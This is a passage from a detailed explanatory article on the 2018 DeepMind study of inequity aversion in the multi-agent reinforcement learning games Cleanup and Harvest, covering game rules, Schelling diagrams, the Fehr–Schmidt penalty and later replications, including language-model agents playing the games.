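# Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest: the 2018 DeepMind study of cooperation among learning agents

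## The problem the study addressed and the two games it introduced

In 2018 Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and ten colleagues at the AI company DeepMind in London published *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Inequity aversion is the economists' term for a dislike of unequal outcomes, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games about money. Hughes and colleagues asked whether building this dislike into the reward of computer agents that learn by trial and error would get a group of them to cooperate where selfish agents fail.

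In a social dilemma, each individual gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The sociologist Peter Kollock divided dilemmas with many participants into two kinds, and the 2018 paper has a game for each. In a public goods dilemma, a person gives up something to provide a resource that everybody shares, as when farmers spend days maintaining a common irrigation canal. In a commons dilemma, a person takes something for private benefit and depletes a shared resource, such as a fishery. In both examples, the harm from selfishness is delayed. A farmer who stays at home avoids the work today, but the canal silts up over months. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting, or acting selfishly, benefits the individual immediately and harms the group later.

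Game theorists have mostly studied social dilemmas as matrix games, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect and a table gives the payoffs. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that real-life cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, and built two-player Markov games to study it. A Markov game runs over many steps; the players' joint actions change a shared state, and each player receives its own rewards. A Markov game with the structure of a social dilemma is a sequential social dilemma. Later that year, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents into a game about a shared stock of apples, which Harvest follows closely. The 2018 paper extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma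 from two players to any number, added a public goods game, and changed the rewards the agents learn from.

Five agents play each game. Each sees only a 15×15-square window around itself and learns independently by reinforcement learning, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to reward. The learning algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), trains a neural network both to choose actions and to predict the reward that will follow. It makes an action more likely when the reward is higher than predicted. The study's selfish baseline is an A3C agent that learns only from its own extrinsic reward, the reward that comes from the game itself.

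### The two obstacles, and the case against a joint reward

Hughes and colleagues name two reasons why cooperation is hard to learn in these games. One is that the agents have to arrive at a good arrangement collectively, and no agent can bring it about alone. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, a single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples without using them up. With twelve agents on a larger map, learning made things worse for a long stretch. The agents all became better at collecting apples and depleted the supply, so at the low point the group collected less than half as many per episode as at the start of training, when the agents were still moving at random.

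The other obstacle is temporal credit assignment, which is learning which earlier actions caused a later reward or loss. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its reward immediately, but the resulting loss is the apples that don't grow over the next several hundred steps, during which four other agents also affect the outcome. The reward doesn't indicate which action caused the loss. Learning algorithms also discount delayed rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Perolat and colleagues used in their experiments, an apple 200 steps in the future counts for about 13% of an apple now.

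Rewarding every agent with the group's total would remove the conflict of interest, but Hughes and colleagues dismiss this remedy in one sentence, saying that naive training on group reward fails because of the "lazy agent" problem. They cite *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded only for the number of goals it scores. Once one player has become the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player lowers the team's expected reward, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Agents that learn independently from a team reward also cannot distinguish the reward for their own actions from the reward for teammates' actions, many of which they do not see. Sunehag and colleagues expect both problems to get worse as the number of agents grows.

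This argument applies only to the naive version of joint reward. Sunehag and colleagues tested two-player games, and their paper's main purpose was to propose a fix, a network that learns to split the team's value into a part for each agent. Later, in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht trained six agents in an open-source copy of Cleanup with a different learning algorithm. The agents earned more in two teams of three, or three teams of two, with rewards shared equally within each team, than when all six shared rewards or none did. So a full joint reward was not the best arrangement even for the group's total, though this does not show that it is useless.

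Whether joint reward is a fair alternative depends on the purpose of the research. In the reviews that NIPS (now NeurIPS) published in 2018, Reviewer 1 liked the paper and recommended it, but wanted the introduction to state its goal. If the goal was to design agents for a setting where one designer controls all of them, such as robot soccer, the reviewer asked why they shouldn't just optimise the joint reward. If the designer controls only some of the agents, a dislike of being ahead seemed like a bad idea to the reviewer, because it makes an agent easy to exploit. And if the goal was to study which habits evolve in a population, the reviewer wanted to see what each type of agent earns in mixed groups.

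The authors responded with a new introduction, which Reviewer 2 found much clearer, and pointed readers to the supplement for more on their motives. The purpose they give in the published paper is to explain how cooperation among people emerges from individual behaviour. Classical rational-choice models predict that cooperation in intertemporal dilemmas is impossible, yet decades of fieldwork and laboratory experiments have found people managing it. A joint reward is largely irrelevant to this purpose, because individual people don't receive the whole group's earnings. The worry about exploitation still applies, because people who dislike being ahead live among others who don't mind it.

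The authors also softened the claim in their title between versions. In March 2018 they wrote that inequity aversion "resolves" intertemporal social dilemmas, but in the final title they wrote that it "improves cooperation in" them. They still use "resolves" in the published introduction.

### Cleanup

Cleanup is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a separate river (the paper also calls it an aquifer). Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 and is the only way to earn a reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, according to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which uses the same game.

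On each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5. Once waste covers 40% of the river, no more appears. A later paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), describes waste as appearing one unit at a time. That makes one unit every two steps on average, or roughly 500 over an episode if the agents keep the waste below the 40% limit.

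Apple growth depends on how far the river is from that 40% mark. Growth is fastest when the river is clean, falls in a straight line as waste spreads, and stops at 40%. The 2021 paper writes the rule as

growth probability = top probability × (D − F) / (D − A)

where F is the fraction of the river under waste, D is the fraction at which growth stops, and A is the fraction below which growth is at its top rate. Set D to 0.4 and A to zero, and a river with 10% waste produces apples at three quarters of the top rate, while one with 30% waste produces them at a quarter.

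The appendix to the 2018 paper gives a different formula, in which apples appear with probability 0.125x for a "saturation" x of the river. Read literally, this makes apples grow faster as the river gets dirtier. That must be a mistake, because the main text says growth falls linearly with waste. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) also says that pollution slows growth, and that growth stops at 40% pollution. Both the 2020 paper on social diversity and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which documents a suite of multi-agent test games, repeat the confusion. They describe apple growth as "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, just before explaining that pollution stops growth.

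Each episode starts with the waste just past the level at which apples stop growing, so none can appear until an agent cleans. This makes it hard to learn that cleaning is worthwhile, because agents get no apples, and therefore no reward, until one of them has hit the waste by accident often enough.

Agents clean with a special beam that removes waste only a short distance in front of them. A cleaner therefore has to leave the field and work at the river for no reward, while the resulting apples go to whoever is standing in the field. As long as some of the others clean, an agent earns more by staying with the apples, but if all five stay there, none of them gets any. One agent cannot easily clean enough for the whole group. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who studied human players in the game in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision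 game*, observe that a lone cleaner would need a long time, because the waste keeps coming, and would have to be good at moving and aiming.

### Harvest

In Harvest, the commons game, an apple is also worth 1 and an episode also lasts 1,000 steps, but there is no river, and whether an eaten apple grows back depends on the apples around it. The game counts the apples remaining within two squares of the empty spot, measured along rows and columns, an area of twelve squares. The table gives the chance of regrowth on each step and the average wait, which is one divided by that chance if the number of neighbouring apples stays the same.

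| Apples within distance 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Suppose a square block of four apples has no others near it. If an agent eats one, the empty spot has three neighbours, so the apple grows back in about 20 steps. Agents that always left three apples could take about 50 from this block in an episode. If they eat two, each takes 50 steps to grow back, and if they eat three, each takes 200 steps, a fifth of the episode. If they eat all four, none grow back until the next episode, and the block yields only four apples in total.

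Fifty apples shared among five agents is ten each, which is better than grabbing all four. But an agent that leaves three apples cannot stop another agent from eating them, and if they will be eaten anyway, it does better to eat them first. Eating the last apple also earns the same reward as eating the first, so an agent cannot tell from the reward on that step that this apple was keeping the patch alive.

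The starting layout of the actual map links some of the patches, some more precariously than others, and an emptied patch can refill from its edge if an apple survives within two squares of it. Agents that harvest sustainably therefore have to pick from the dense regions and spare the apples that connect one patch to another. Perolat and colleagues' game had the same kind of rule, but regrowth was faster when many apples were nearby. With five or more, it took ten steps on average, half the shortest wait in Harvest.

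### The fining beam

In both games, agents can also punish one another by firing a beam. If the beam hits another agent, the target loses 50 and the agent that fired loses 1. A miss carries no penalty. No agent receives the fine, so each hit reduces the collective return, the group's total extrinsic reward, by the worth of 51 apples. The agent that fired also ends up with less extrinsic reward unless the target then behaves in a way that leaves it more apples. The researchers included the beam because costly punishment is very important in human dilemmas of this kind, and earlier experiments with people had let participants pay a fee to fine each other.

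Perolat and colleagues had instead used a beam that removed the target from play for 25 steps and left both scores alone. They thought this was more realistic because the punishment acts inside the game. As their agents learned to shoot each other, fewer were harvesting at any moment, and this had the large side effect of letting the stock of apples recover. A fine leaves all five agents on the map, so if the apples in Harvest last longer, the agents must be harvesting differently. The version of Cleanup in *Melting Pot 2.0* went back to removal, this time for 50 steps, and has seven players, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of 2018.

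## How Schelling diagrams show that the games are social dilemmas

Under the rules of Cleanup and Harvest, selfish play seems likely to benefit the individual and hurt the group. Confirming this requires experiments, because an agent's reward over 1,000 steps depends on how well it moves, aims and times its harvest, which nobody can calculate from the rules. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained some agents to cooperate and others to defect, measured each kind's rewards, and plotted them in a Schelling diagram.

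### From a payoff matrix to two curves

A payoff matrix for two players with two choices each has four cells, and each cell holds one payoff per player. Leibo and colleagues summarised their two-player games this way in 2017. Each additional player doubles the number of cells, so five players need a five-dimensional matrix with 32 cells and 160 payoffs, which is too much to take in at a glance.

The economist Thomas Schelling used a simpler picture in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which starts from ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He assumed that all players are in the same position, and that a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many of the others choose each way. The whole game can then be drawn as two curves, one for each choice, that plot a player's payoff against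 the number of others who cooperate. With five players, each curve has five points, for zero to four cooperating others, so ten numbers are enough to describe the game.

For a given number of other players cooperating, the higher curve in the diagram shows which choice gives a player more reward. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) has an example from a game in which each of six players either paddles or flails. If three of the other five paddle, the sixth player gets about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so the paddling curve is higher at that point.

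Write C(k) for the payoff of a cooperator, and D(k) for the payoff of a defector, when k of the other players cooperate. With N players, k runs from 0 to N−1. The 2018 paper instead counts every cooperator in the group, including the player in question, so one of its conditions refers, read literally, to a cooperator's payoff in a group with no cooperators. Counting only the others avoids this. A game is then a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

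1. C(N−1) > D(0). Players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(N−1) > C(0). A cooperator earns more among cooperators than alone among defectors.
3. At least one of two temptations to defect is present. Fear means D(0) > C(0), so that defecting pays more when everyone else defects. Greed means D(N−1) > C(N−1), so that defecting pays more when everyone else cooperates.

Three classic two-player games meet this definition in different ways. The payoffs below are illustrative. With two players, k can only be 0 or 1.

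| Game | C(1): both cooperate | D(0): both defect | C(0): cooperate alone | D(1): defect alone | Fear | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | no | yes |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes | no |

The curves also show the Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection curve is higher at both points, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. In Stag Hunt, the curves cross. A player does better by defecting against a defector (1 instead of 0) and by cooperating with a cooperator (4 instead of 3), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a pair can get stuck in the worse one. In Chicken, the curves cross the other way. A player does better by cooperating if the other defects and by defecting if the other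 cooperates, so in equilibrium one player cooperates and the other defects.

A larger group can also have an equilibrium of the Chicken type, with some players cooperating and others not, where the defection curve rises above the cooperation curve. To the left of this crossing, a defector gains by cooperating, and to the right, a cooperator gains by defecting. Schelling pointed out that if both curves slope upwards, the crossing cannot be the best outcome for the group, because everybody would gain if a few more players cooperated. He thought the general problem was any situation in which separate choices leave people worse off than coordinated ones would, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma was not very special once many people were involved. The 2018 paper's definition of a social dilemma is similarly broad.

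### The extra condition for an intertemporal dilemma

A Schelling diagram of this kind plots average returns and has no time axis, so Hughes and colleagues add a short-term condition for a dilemma to count as intertemporal. Whatever the rest of the group does, the behaviour that earns a player the most over the next few steps must be a defecting one.

The authors argue from the rules of both games that defecting earns an agent more than cooperating in the short term, but they did not measure returns over short periods. The argument seems sound for Harvest, since an agent next to the last apple in a patch earns more on the next step by eating it than by leaving it. It fits Cleanup less well, because an episode begins with no apples, so an agent earns nothing over the first few steps whether it cleans or waits. Defecting earns more only once somebody has cleaned enough for apples to grow.

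### How the researchers made cooperators and defectors

Cooperating in these games takes a series of actions, so the researchers needed policies (rules for choosing actions from what the agent sees) that they could label as cooperative or defecting. They produced these policies by changing the games during training.

In Cleanup, the researchers created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, so these agents could only wait for apples. The remaining agents could still free-ride, so the researchers added a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean. In Harvest, the researchers created cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and left the others free to pick any apples. The paper doesn't specify how large the group reward was or what density counted as sparse.

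Both diagrams show that an individual gains by defecting, while everyone earns more as more agents cooperate, according to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reprints them. In Cleanup, the defection curve starts at the bottom because five agents that cannot clean never get an apple. The curve rises as more of the others clean, and with four cleaners a defector earns more than a fifth cleaner would. Cleanup therefore shows greed but no fear. The rules nearly guarantee the absence of fear, because a lone cleaner who gets even a few apples earns more than a defector among defectors.

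Harvest also has greed, since an agent gains by defecting when the others cooperate. It is harder to tell whether Harvest has fear too, and the 2018 paper doesn't name the temptation. According to the social influence paper, even exploited agents earn more than they would if everybody defected. If that holds for a lone cooperator among four defectors, then C(0) is above D(0) and the 2018 version of Harvest has no fear either.

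### Whether the diagrams prove it

The Schelling diagrams establish at most that Cleanup and Harvest are dilemmas for the policies that this training produced, because Hughes and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game together with two chosen sets of policies. Their claim that the diagrams "prove that our environments are indeed social dilemmas" is therefore too strong. In Cleanup, for example, an obvious strategy is to clean for a third of the episode and harvest for the rest. It may do better than policies from either set, but it could appear on the diagram only if training produced it.

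The curves also depend on how well the agents learned. Agents that clean poorly would lower the cooperation curve and make defecting look more attractive than it is. The comparison at a given k also differs slightly from the one in the definition, in which one player switches and the others behave as before. The researchers trained groups with different mixes of agents, so the players around a cooperator may have learned to behave differently from those around a defector, even when the same number of them cooperate.

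The diagrams are still a sensible measurement of whether an agent gains by free-riding when the others behave roughly as cooperators should.

### Human players in Cleanup

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for groups of five people playing Cleanup. This provides a separate check, because nobody had trained the people to cooperate or defect. The researchers classified the players afterwards, using a statistical method that split their counts of cleaning steps into two clusters, each as uniform as possible. The split fell at 76 steps per episode, so anyone at or above that number was a cooperator for that episode and anyone below it was a defector. The payoff was the number of apples eaten, not counting fines.

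| Situation | Average apples per person |
|---|---|
| Cooperator, four others cooperate: C(4) | 372.2 |
| Defector, nobody cooperates: D(0) | 109.6 |
| Cooperator, nobody else cooperates: C(0) | 150.0 |
| Defector, four others cooperate: D(4) | 465.5 |

The first two conditions hold easily. So does greed, since a defector among four cooperators ate about 93 more apples than a fifth cooperator would, a gain of a quarter. Fear does not hold, because a lone cleaner ate about 40 more apples than a defector in a group of defectors. For people, then, Cleanup resembles Chicken, in which someone should give way and do the work, but each player would rather someone else did.

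Many of the people the cut-off classed as defectors must have cleaned a little, because people in all-defector groups ate 109.6 apples each, and there would have been no apples if nobody had cleaned. The human diagram therefore compares people who cleaned more with people who cleaned less, whereas the 2018 diagram compares agents that could clean with agents that could not. People also chose their own roles, so those who cleaned a lot may have differed from the rest in skill.

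A second analysis by the same researchers found the same conflict between individual and group without using a cut-off to separate cooperators from defectors. Within a group, each cleaning step that a person contributed above the group's average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the others. But when a group's average contribution was one step higher, its members ate 3.69 more apples on average.

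### Later diagrams of the two games

Researchers still use these diagrams to check new versions of the games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt Cleanup, Harvest and several other dilemmas to run on graphics processors, where agents train at least 50 times faster than in *Melting Pot 2.0*. They trained cooperators on the whole group's reward and defectors on their own, without taking away any abilities from either type. The 2018 paper had dismissed this joint reward as ineffective, but it worked well enough in this version of Cleanup, where agents trained on it cleaned about 110 river squares and selfish agents cleaned about 9.

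In Cleanup, results averaged over 30 episodes again showed greed. But apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, so a lone cleaner had nothing to gain. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also reports greed in Cleanup, where a defector alongside three cooperators earned more than a fourth cooperator would have.

Results for Harvest have been less consistent. In *SocialJax*, all three Harvest layouts showed fear, but an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did, as in Stag Hunt. In the open layout, a single defector ruined the others' returns, because it took the last apple in each patch while the cooperators held back even more than usual. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports both fear and greed in a two-player Harvest, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, but notes that this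 depends on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), where some agents earn more per apple or have a longer-range beam, cooperators earned less than defectors. That study barred cooperators from firing the beam and from picking apples in sparse areas.

Harvest is a dilemma in all of these versions, but the reason to defect changes with the map, the regrowth rates and how researchers produce cooperators. A method that gets agents to cooperate in one version may therefore not work in another.

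*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) extended both games to settings where the players don't know all the rules. Joel Leibo, who co-led the 2018 study, is a co-author. In OpenCleanup, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order before it can remove waste, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. In OpenHarvest, the points for an apple and the speed at which it regrows depend on its colour and ripeness in ways the agents must discover. Each game has more than 57 million possible rule sets. The researchers draw one at random together with a map, and keep both fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps so agents can learn from one trial to the next.

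The players are language models that read a text description of what their agent sees and reply with an action. They cannot talk to each other, but they keep notes between trials. To draw the Schelling diagrams, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna play all five agents and changed one item in its instructions. Cooperators were told that they cared about the whole group, and defectors were told that they cared only about their own score. Defectors were still free to clean. The diagrams showed greed without fear in OpenCleanup, as with human players, and both greed and fear in OpenHarvest. They are based on only three sampled settings for each mix of agents, so the exact heights of the curves are probably not very reliable.

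In the main experiment, eight models played in teams of five copies without these roles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In OpenHarvest, it earned 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six. Part of its lead came from waiting for apples to ripen. It ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, and no other model exceeded 52%. Its apples also lasted longer, but every team ran out before the end of every trial. In OpenCleanup, most teams improved after the first trial as they learned which tools worked. Then, in nearly all of them, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and some wrote in their notes that they could leave it to the others.

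The researchers also put five different models in one group, and the results fit the diagrams well. In OpenCleanup, where an agent does better by cooperating alone than by defecting along with everyone else, Claude noticed that others had stopped cleaning but kept cleaning anyway. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, but the group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, where an agent does better by defecting whatever the others do, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, which it called "futile" in its notes, and the group emptied the map as fast as the weaker teams had.

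## How the penalty for inequality works

The researchers kept the rules of Cleanup and Harvest but changed the reward that the agents learn from. Each agent still gets its extrinsic reward, minus one penalty for earning less than the others and another for earning more. The original formula describes people who each receive a single sum of money at the end of an experiment, so it has to be modified for a game of 1,000 steps.

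### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain why people look selfish in some experiments and fair in others. Across a dozen public goods experiments, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. In another experiment that let participants pay to punish one another, about 80% contributed everything they had. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are selfish while others dislike inequality, and that the rules of the game determine which type's behavior prevails.

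In their model, a player's utility (how good the outcome is for that player) is

U_i = x_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over the N−1 other players. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind everyone richer, and its weight α is the strength of envy. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of everyone poorer, and its weight β is the strength of guilt. Dividing by N−1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger. A player in the middle pays both penalties, but inequality among the other players costs nothing.

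Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the weight β is no larger than the weight α, because people in an earlier experiment minded being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. In a two-player game, a richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the richer player would throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. They saw no reason for an upper limit on α. A poorer player with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make the richer one lose $1.25.

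In the March 2018 version of *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues report that an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05 worked best of the values they tried. Suppose three free-riders in Cleanup earn 6 apples each and two cleaners earn 1 each. A free-rider is 5 ahead of each cleaner, so guilt reduces its payoff by 0.05 × (5 + 5)/4 = 0.125, or about 2%. A cleaner is 5 behind each free-rider, so envy reduces its payoff by 5 × (5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 18.75, to −17.75.

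### Rewards that arrive at different steps

The Fehr–Schmidt formula uses one final payoff per player, but in a Markov game agents receive rewards throughout the game. Suppose one agent eats an apple on step 100 and another eats one on step 103. A step-by-step comparison puts the first agent ahead on step 100 and behind on step 103, so each agent receives one guilt penalty and one envy penalty, even though they have eaten the same amount. On steps when nobody eats, there is no penalty, however unequal the agents' totals are.

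Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing smoothed rewards. Each agent has a trace, a running record of its rewards in which older rewards count for less:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t−1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is the agent's extrinsic reward on step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly past rewards fade from the trace. The trace resets at the start of each episode. If γλ = 0.9, eating an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace, and that contribution falls to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty. In the example above, the first agent's trace has fallen to 0.73 by step 103, when the second agent's rises to 1, so the gap between them is only 0.27.

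The agent learns from its reward on each step minus the penalties on these traces:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N−1) × Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

The published equation has the wrong indices in the guilt term. The version above matches *Fairness over Equality*. The March equation had a different error: it multiplied each trace by the reward on the current step. Read literally, this would set an agent's trace to zero on every step when it ate nothing, which defeats the purpose of smoothing.

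An agent needs to know the other agents' rewards to compare them with its own, so Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe all the smoothed rewards on each step, including those of agents outside its 15×15 window. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that this information is rarely available outside simulations, because people can see what others do but not how rewarding it is for them. Their agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what they observe of them. In *Fairness over Equality*, an agent reads the smoothed rewards of the agents it can see and gets older estimates for the rest from those neighbours.

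### Why the weights look so different from people's

A trace fades gradually, so the same apple incurs a penalty on many steps. Suppose all five agents are level and one eats an apple. With γλ = 0.9, guilt costs it 0.05 on that step, 0.045 on the next, 0.0405 on the one after, and so on until the others catch up. If nobody eats again, the total is

β / (1 − γλ) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5

ignoring the discounting of later steps. One apple therefore costs half an apple in guilt. It also costs each of the four other agents 12.5 in envy, if their α is 5.

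The total guilt weight depends heavily on how fast the trace fades. *Fairness over Equality* used λ = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, which would give a total of 0.46 for β = 0.05. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), the inequity-averse agents in Cleanup had no envy, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.95, which would give a total of 0.84 with the same discount factor.

The agents' weights are not directly comparable with estimates for people, because those estimates apply to a single final payoff. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that fitted bargaining experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles.

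| Source | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, best values for agents | 5 | 0.05 |
| Fehr and Schmidt, assumed shares of people | 0 (30%), 0.5 (30%), 1 (30%), 4 (10%) | 0 (30%), 0.25 (30%), 0.6 (40%) |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, average for people (95% interval) | 0.467 (0.302 to 0.642) | 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396) |

Taken at face value, the agents' guilt weight is less than a sixth of the average person's. But if the guilt penalty for one apple adds up to 0.5 over time, they have more guilt than the average person. The ratio between the envy and guilt weights is a safer comparison, because the trace multiplies both by the same factor. Envy is 100 times as strong as guilt in the weights that worked best for the agents, and about 1.4 times as strong in the human averages. Even in people, envy exceeds guilt less consistently than Fehr and Schmidt assumed. It was stronger in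 only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi found.

### Guilt acts directly, envy through fines

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways these penalties can lead to cooperation. In the direct way, guilt makes defecting less attractive to the defector. An agent that takes many apples while others clean is penalized for being ahead. It can reduce the penalty by cleaning, which takes it away from the apples and provides more of them for the others.

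The indirect route starts with envy. An agent that falls behind can narrow the gap by fining a richer agent, since fines count toward smoothed rewards like any other reward. For example, an agent with α = 5 and no guilt has a smoothed reward of 1, as do three others, while a fifth agent has 6. The first agent's envy penalty on this step is 5 × 5/4 = 6.25. If it hits the richer agent with the fining beam, its own smoothed reward drops by 1 to 0 and the target's drops by 50 to −44. It is now 1 behind each of the three others, so its envy penalty is 5 × 3/4 = 3.75. With γλ = 0.9 and no further rewards, the penalties it avoids on this and later steps add up to 25, while firing the beam loses it 1, the reward for one apple.

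The fine would be a waste if the target were only 3 apples ahead. Envy of the target would lower the firing agent's reward by 3.75, but the reward lost by firing would put it behind the other three agents, and envy of them would lower its reward by the same amount. A fined agent that is envious also has a strong reason to retaliate. In the example, it would be about 45 behind everyone else, which would lower its reward by over 220 on that step.

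In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, envy likewise supports cooperation only when people can punish. Without punishment, it makes cooperation harder, because contributors resent the free-riders and stop contributing. With punishment, a single sufficiently envious person can be enough to make everybody contribute, provided that this person is also willing to contribute when the others do. If taking one unit from somebody else costs the punisher c, the single punisher needs

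c < α / ((N−1)(1+α))

The beam takes 1 unit of reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, so c is 0.02, and in a group of five any α above about 0.09 meets the condition. The beam is less precise than the punishment in this model, though, because Fehr and Schmidt's punisher takes just enough to reduce the free-rider's payoff to the punisher's own.

Both routes are also meant to help with temporal credit assignment. The harm from defecting may arrive hundreds of steps later, but guilt arrives as soon as the defector pulls ahead. Envy rises in the other agents at the same moment, and if they respond with a fine, the defector loses 50 while its defection is still recent. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system" and tested the idea by delaying the penalties. They add that fines can keep a cooperative agent from ever learning to defect. An agent defects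 clumsily at first, so its early gains may be too small to make up for the penalties.

The penalty responds to inequality, however, which is only a rough sign of harm. In Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets the same guilt penalty as one that eats an apple from a dense patch, if their traces are otherwise equal. The trace also records only what agents have already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow for it, while one that has just eaten looks rich. Mohamed and colleagues think this explains a result they saw when tuning the penalty in Cleanup, where agents with access to the true rewards harvested nothing under a strong guilt penalty. The researchers had to choose a weak one, and got around the problem by adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to its trace.

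### When the penalties make cooperation pay

Hughes and colleagues use a simple calculation in appendix A.7 of the final paper to show how each penalty changes the incentive to defect. Suppose x of N players cooperate and earn c each, and the others defect and earn d each, with d > c. The appendix swaps the meanings of α and β, so the weights here are g for guilt and h for envy.

A defector is ahead of x players by d − c, so guilt leaves it with about

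d − g × (x/N) × (d − c)

A cooperator is ahead of nobody and keeps c. Cooperation therefore pays once g × x/N is greater than 1, or

x/N > 1/g

Since x/N cannot exceed 1, this requires g > 1. With g = 2, a player does better by cooperating if more than half the players already cooperate. Below that point, defecting is still better, so guilt turns the dilemma into something like Stag Hunt.

Envy depends on the number of defectors instead, because they are the ones to envy. Let h_C be how much envy costs a cooperator for each unit of inequality, and h_D how much it costs a defector through fines. Cooperation pays if

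c − h_C × (1 − x/N) × (d − c) > d − h_D × (1 − x/N) × (d − c)

which simplifies to

1 − x/N > 1/(h_D − h_C)

If h_D − h_C is 2, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting as long as fewer than half the players cooperate. Beyond that point there are too few defectors to provoke enough fines, so defecting gives the higher payoff again, as in Chicken. Envy can therefore start cooperation but has less effect as cooperation spreads, while guilt can only sustain cooperation that already exists.

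The result for envy assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors, which the appendix does not derive. The condition can be met only if h_D exceeds h_C by more than 1, so fines must hurt defectors considerably more than envy hurts cooperators. But envy gives an agent a reason to fine anyone richer, including agents that didn't defect. In Cleanup, the richer agents are mostly the ones that don't clean, but in Harvest, a richer agent might just be better at finding apples in dense patches.

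The condition for guilt is also awkward because it requires a total weight above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. Above that weight, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more from eating an apple than it gains, so it can do better by not eating at all. With β = 0.05, the total passes 1 only if γλ is above 0.95. In Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game, a smaller weight can make contributing worthwhile. If each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, contributing a dollar costs the giver 50 cents but reduces the giver's lead by a full dollar, so a β above 0.5 is enough when the others contribute. The appendix leaves out such returns, but a cleaner in Cleanup gets some of the apples it helps to grow, so the weight it needs may also be below 1.

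Reviewer 2 in the NIPS reviews did not see why payoffs should change linearly with the number of other cooperators. The doubt seems justified, since payoffs in the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup had a threshold. The diagram for human players also showed no fear (an incentive to defect when few others cooperate), which conflicts with the assumption that defectors always earn more. The calculation is best read as showing the direction of each penalty's effect, since its exact thresholds depend on payoffs that the real games don't have.

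### Three games with buttons

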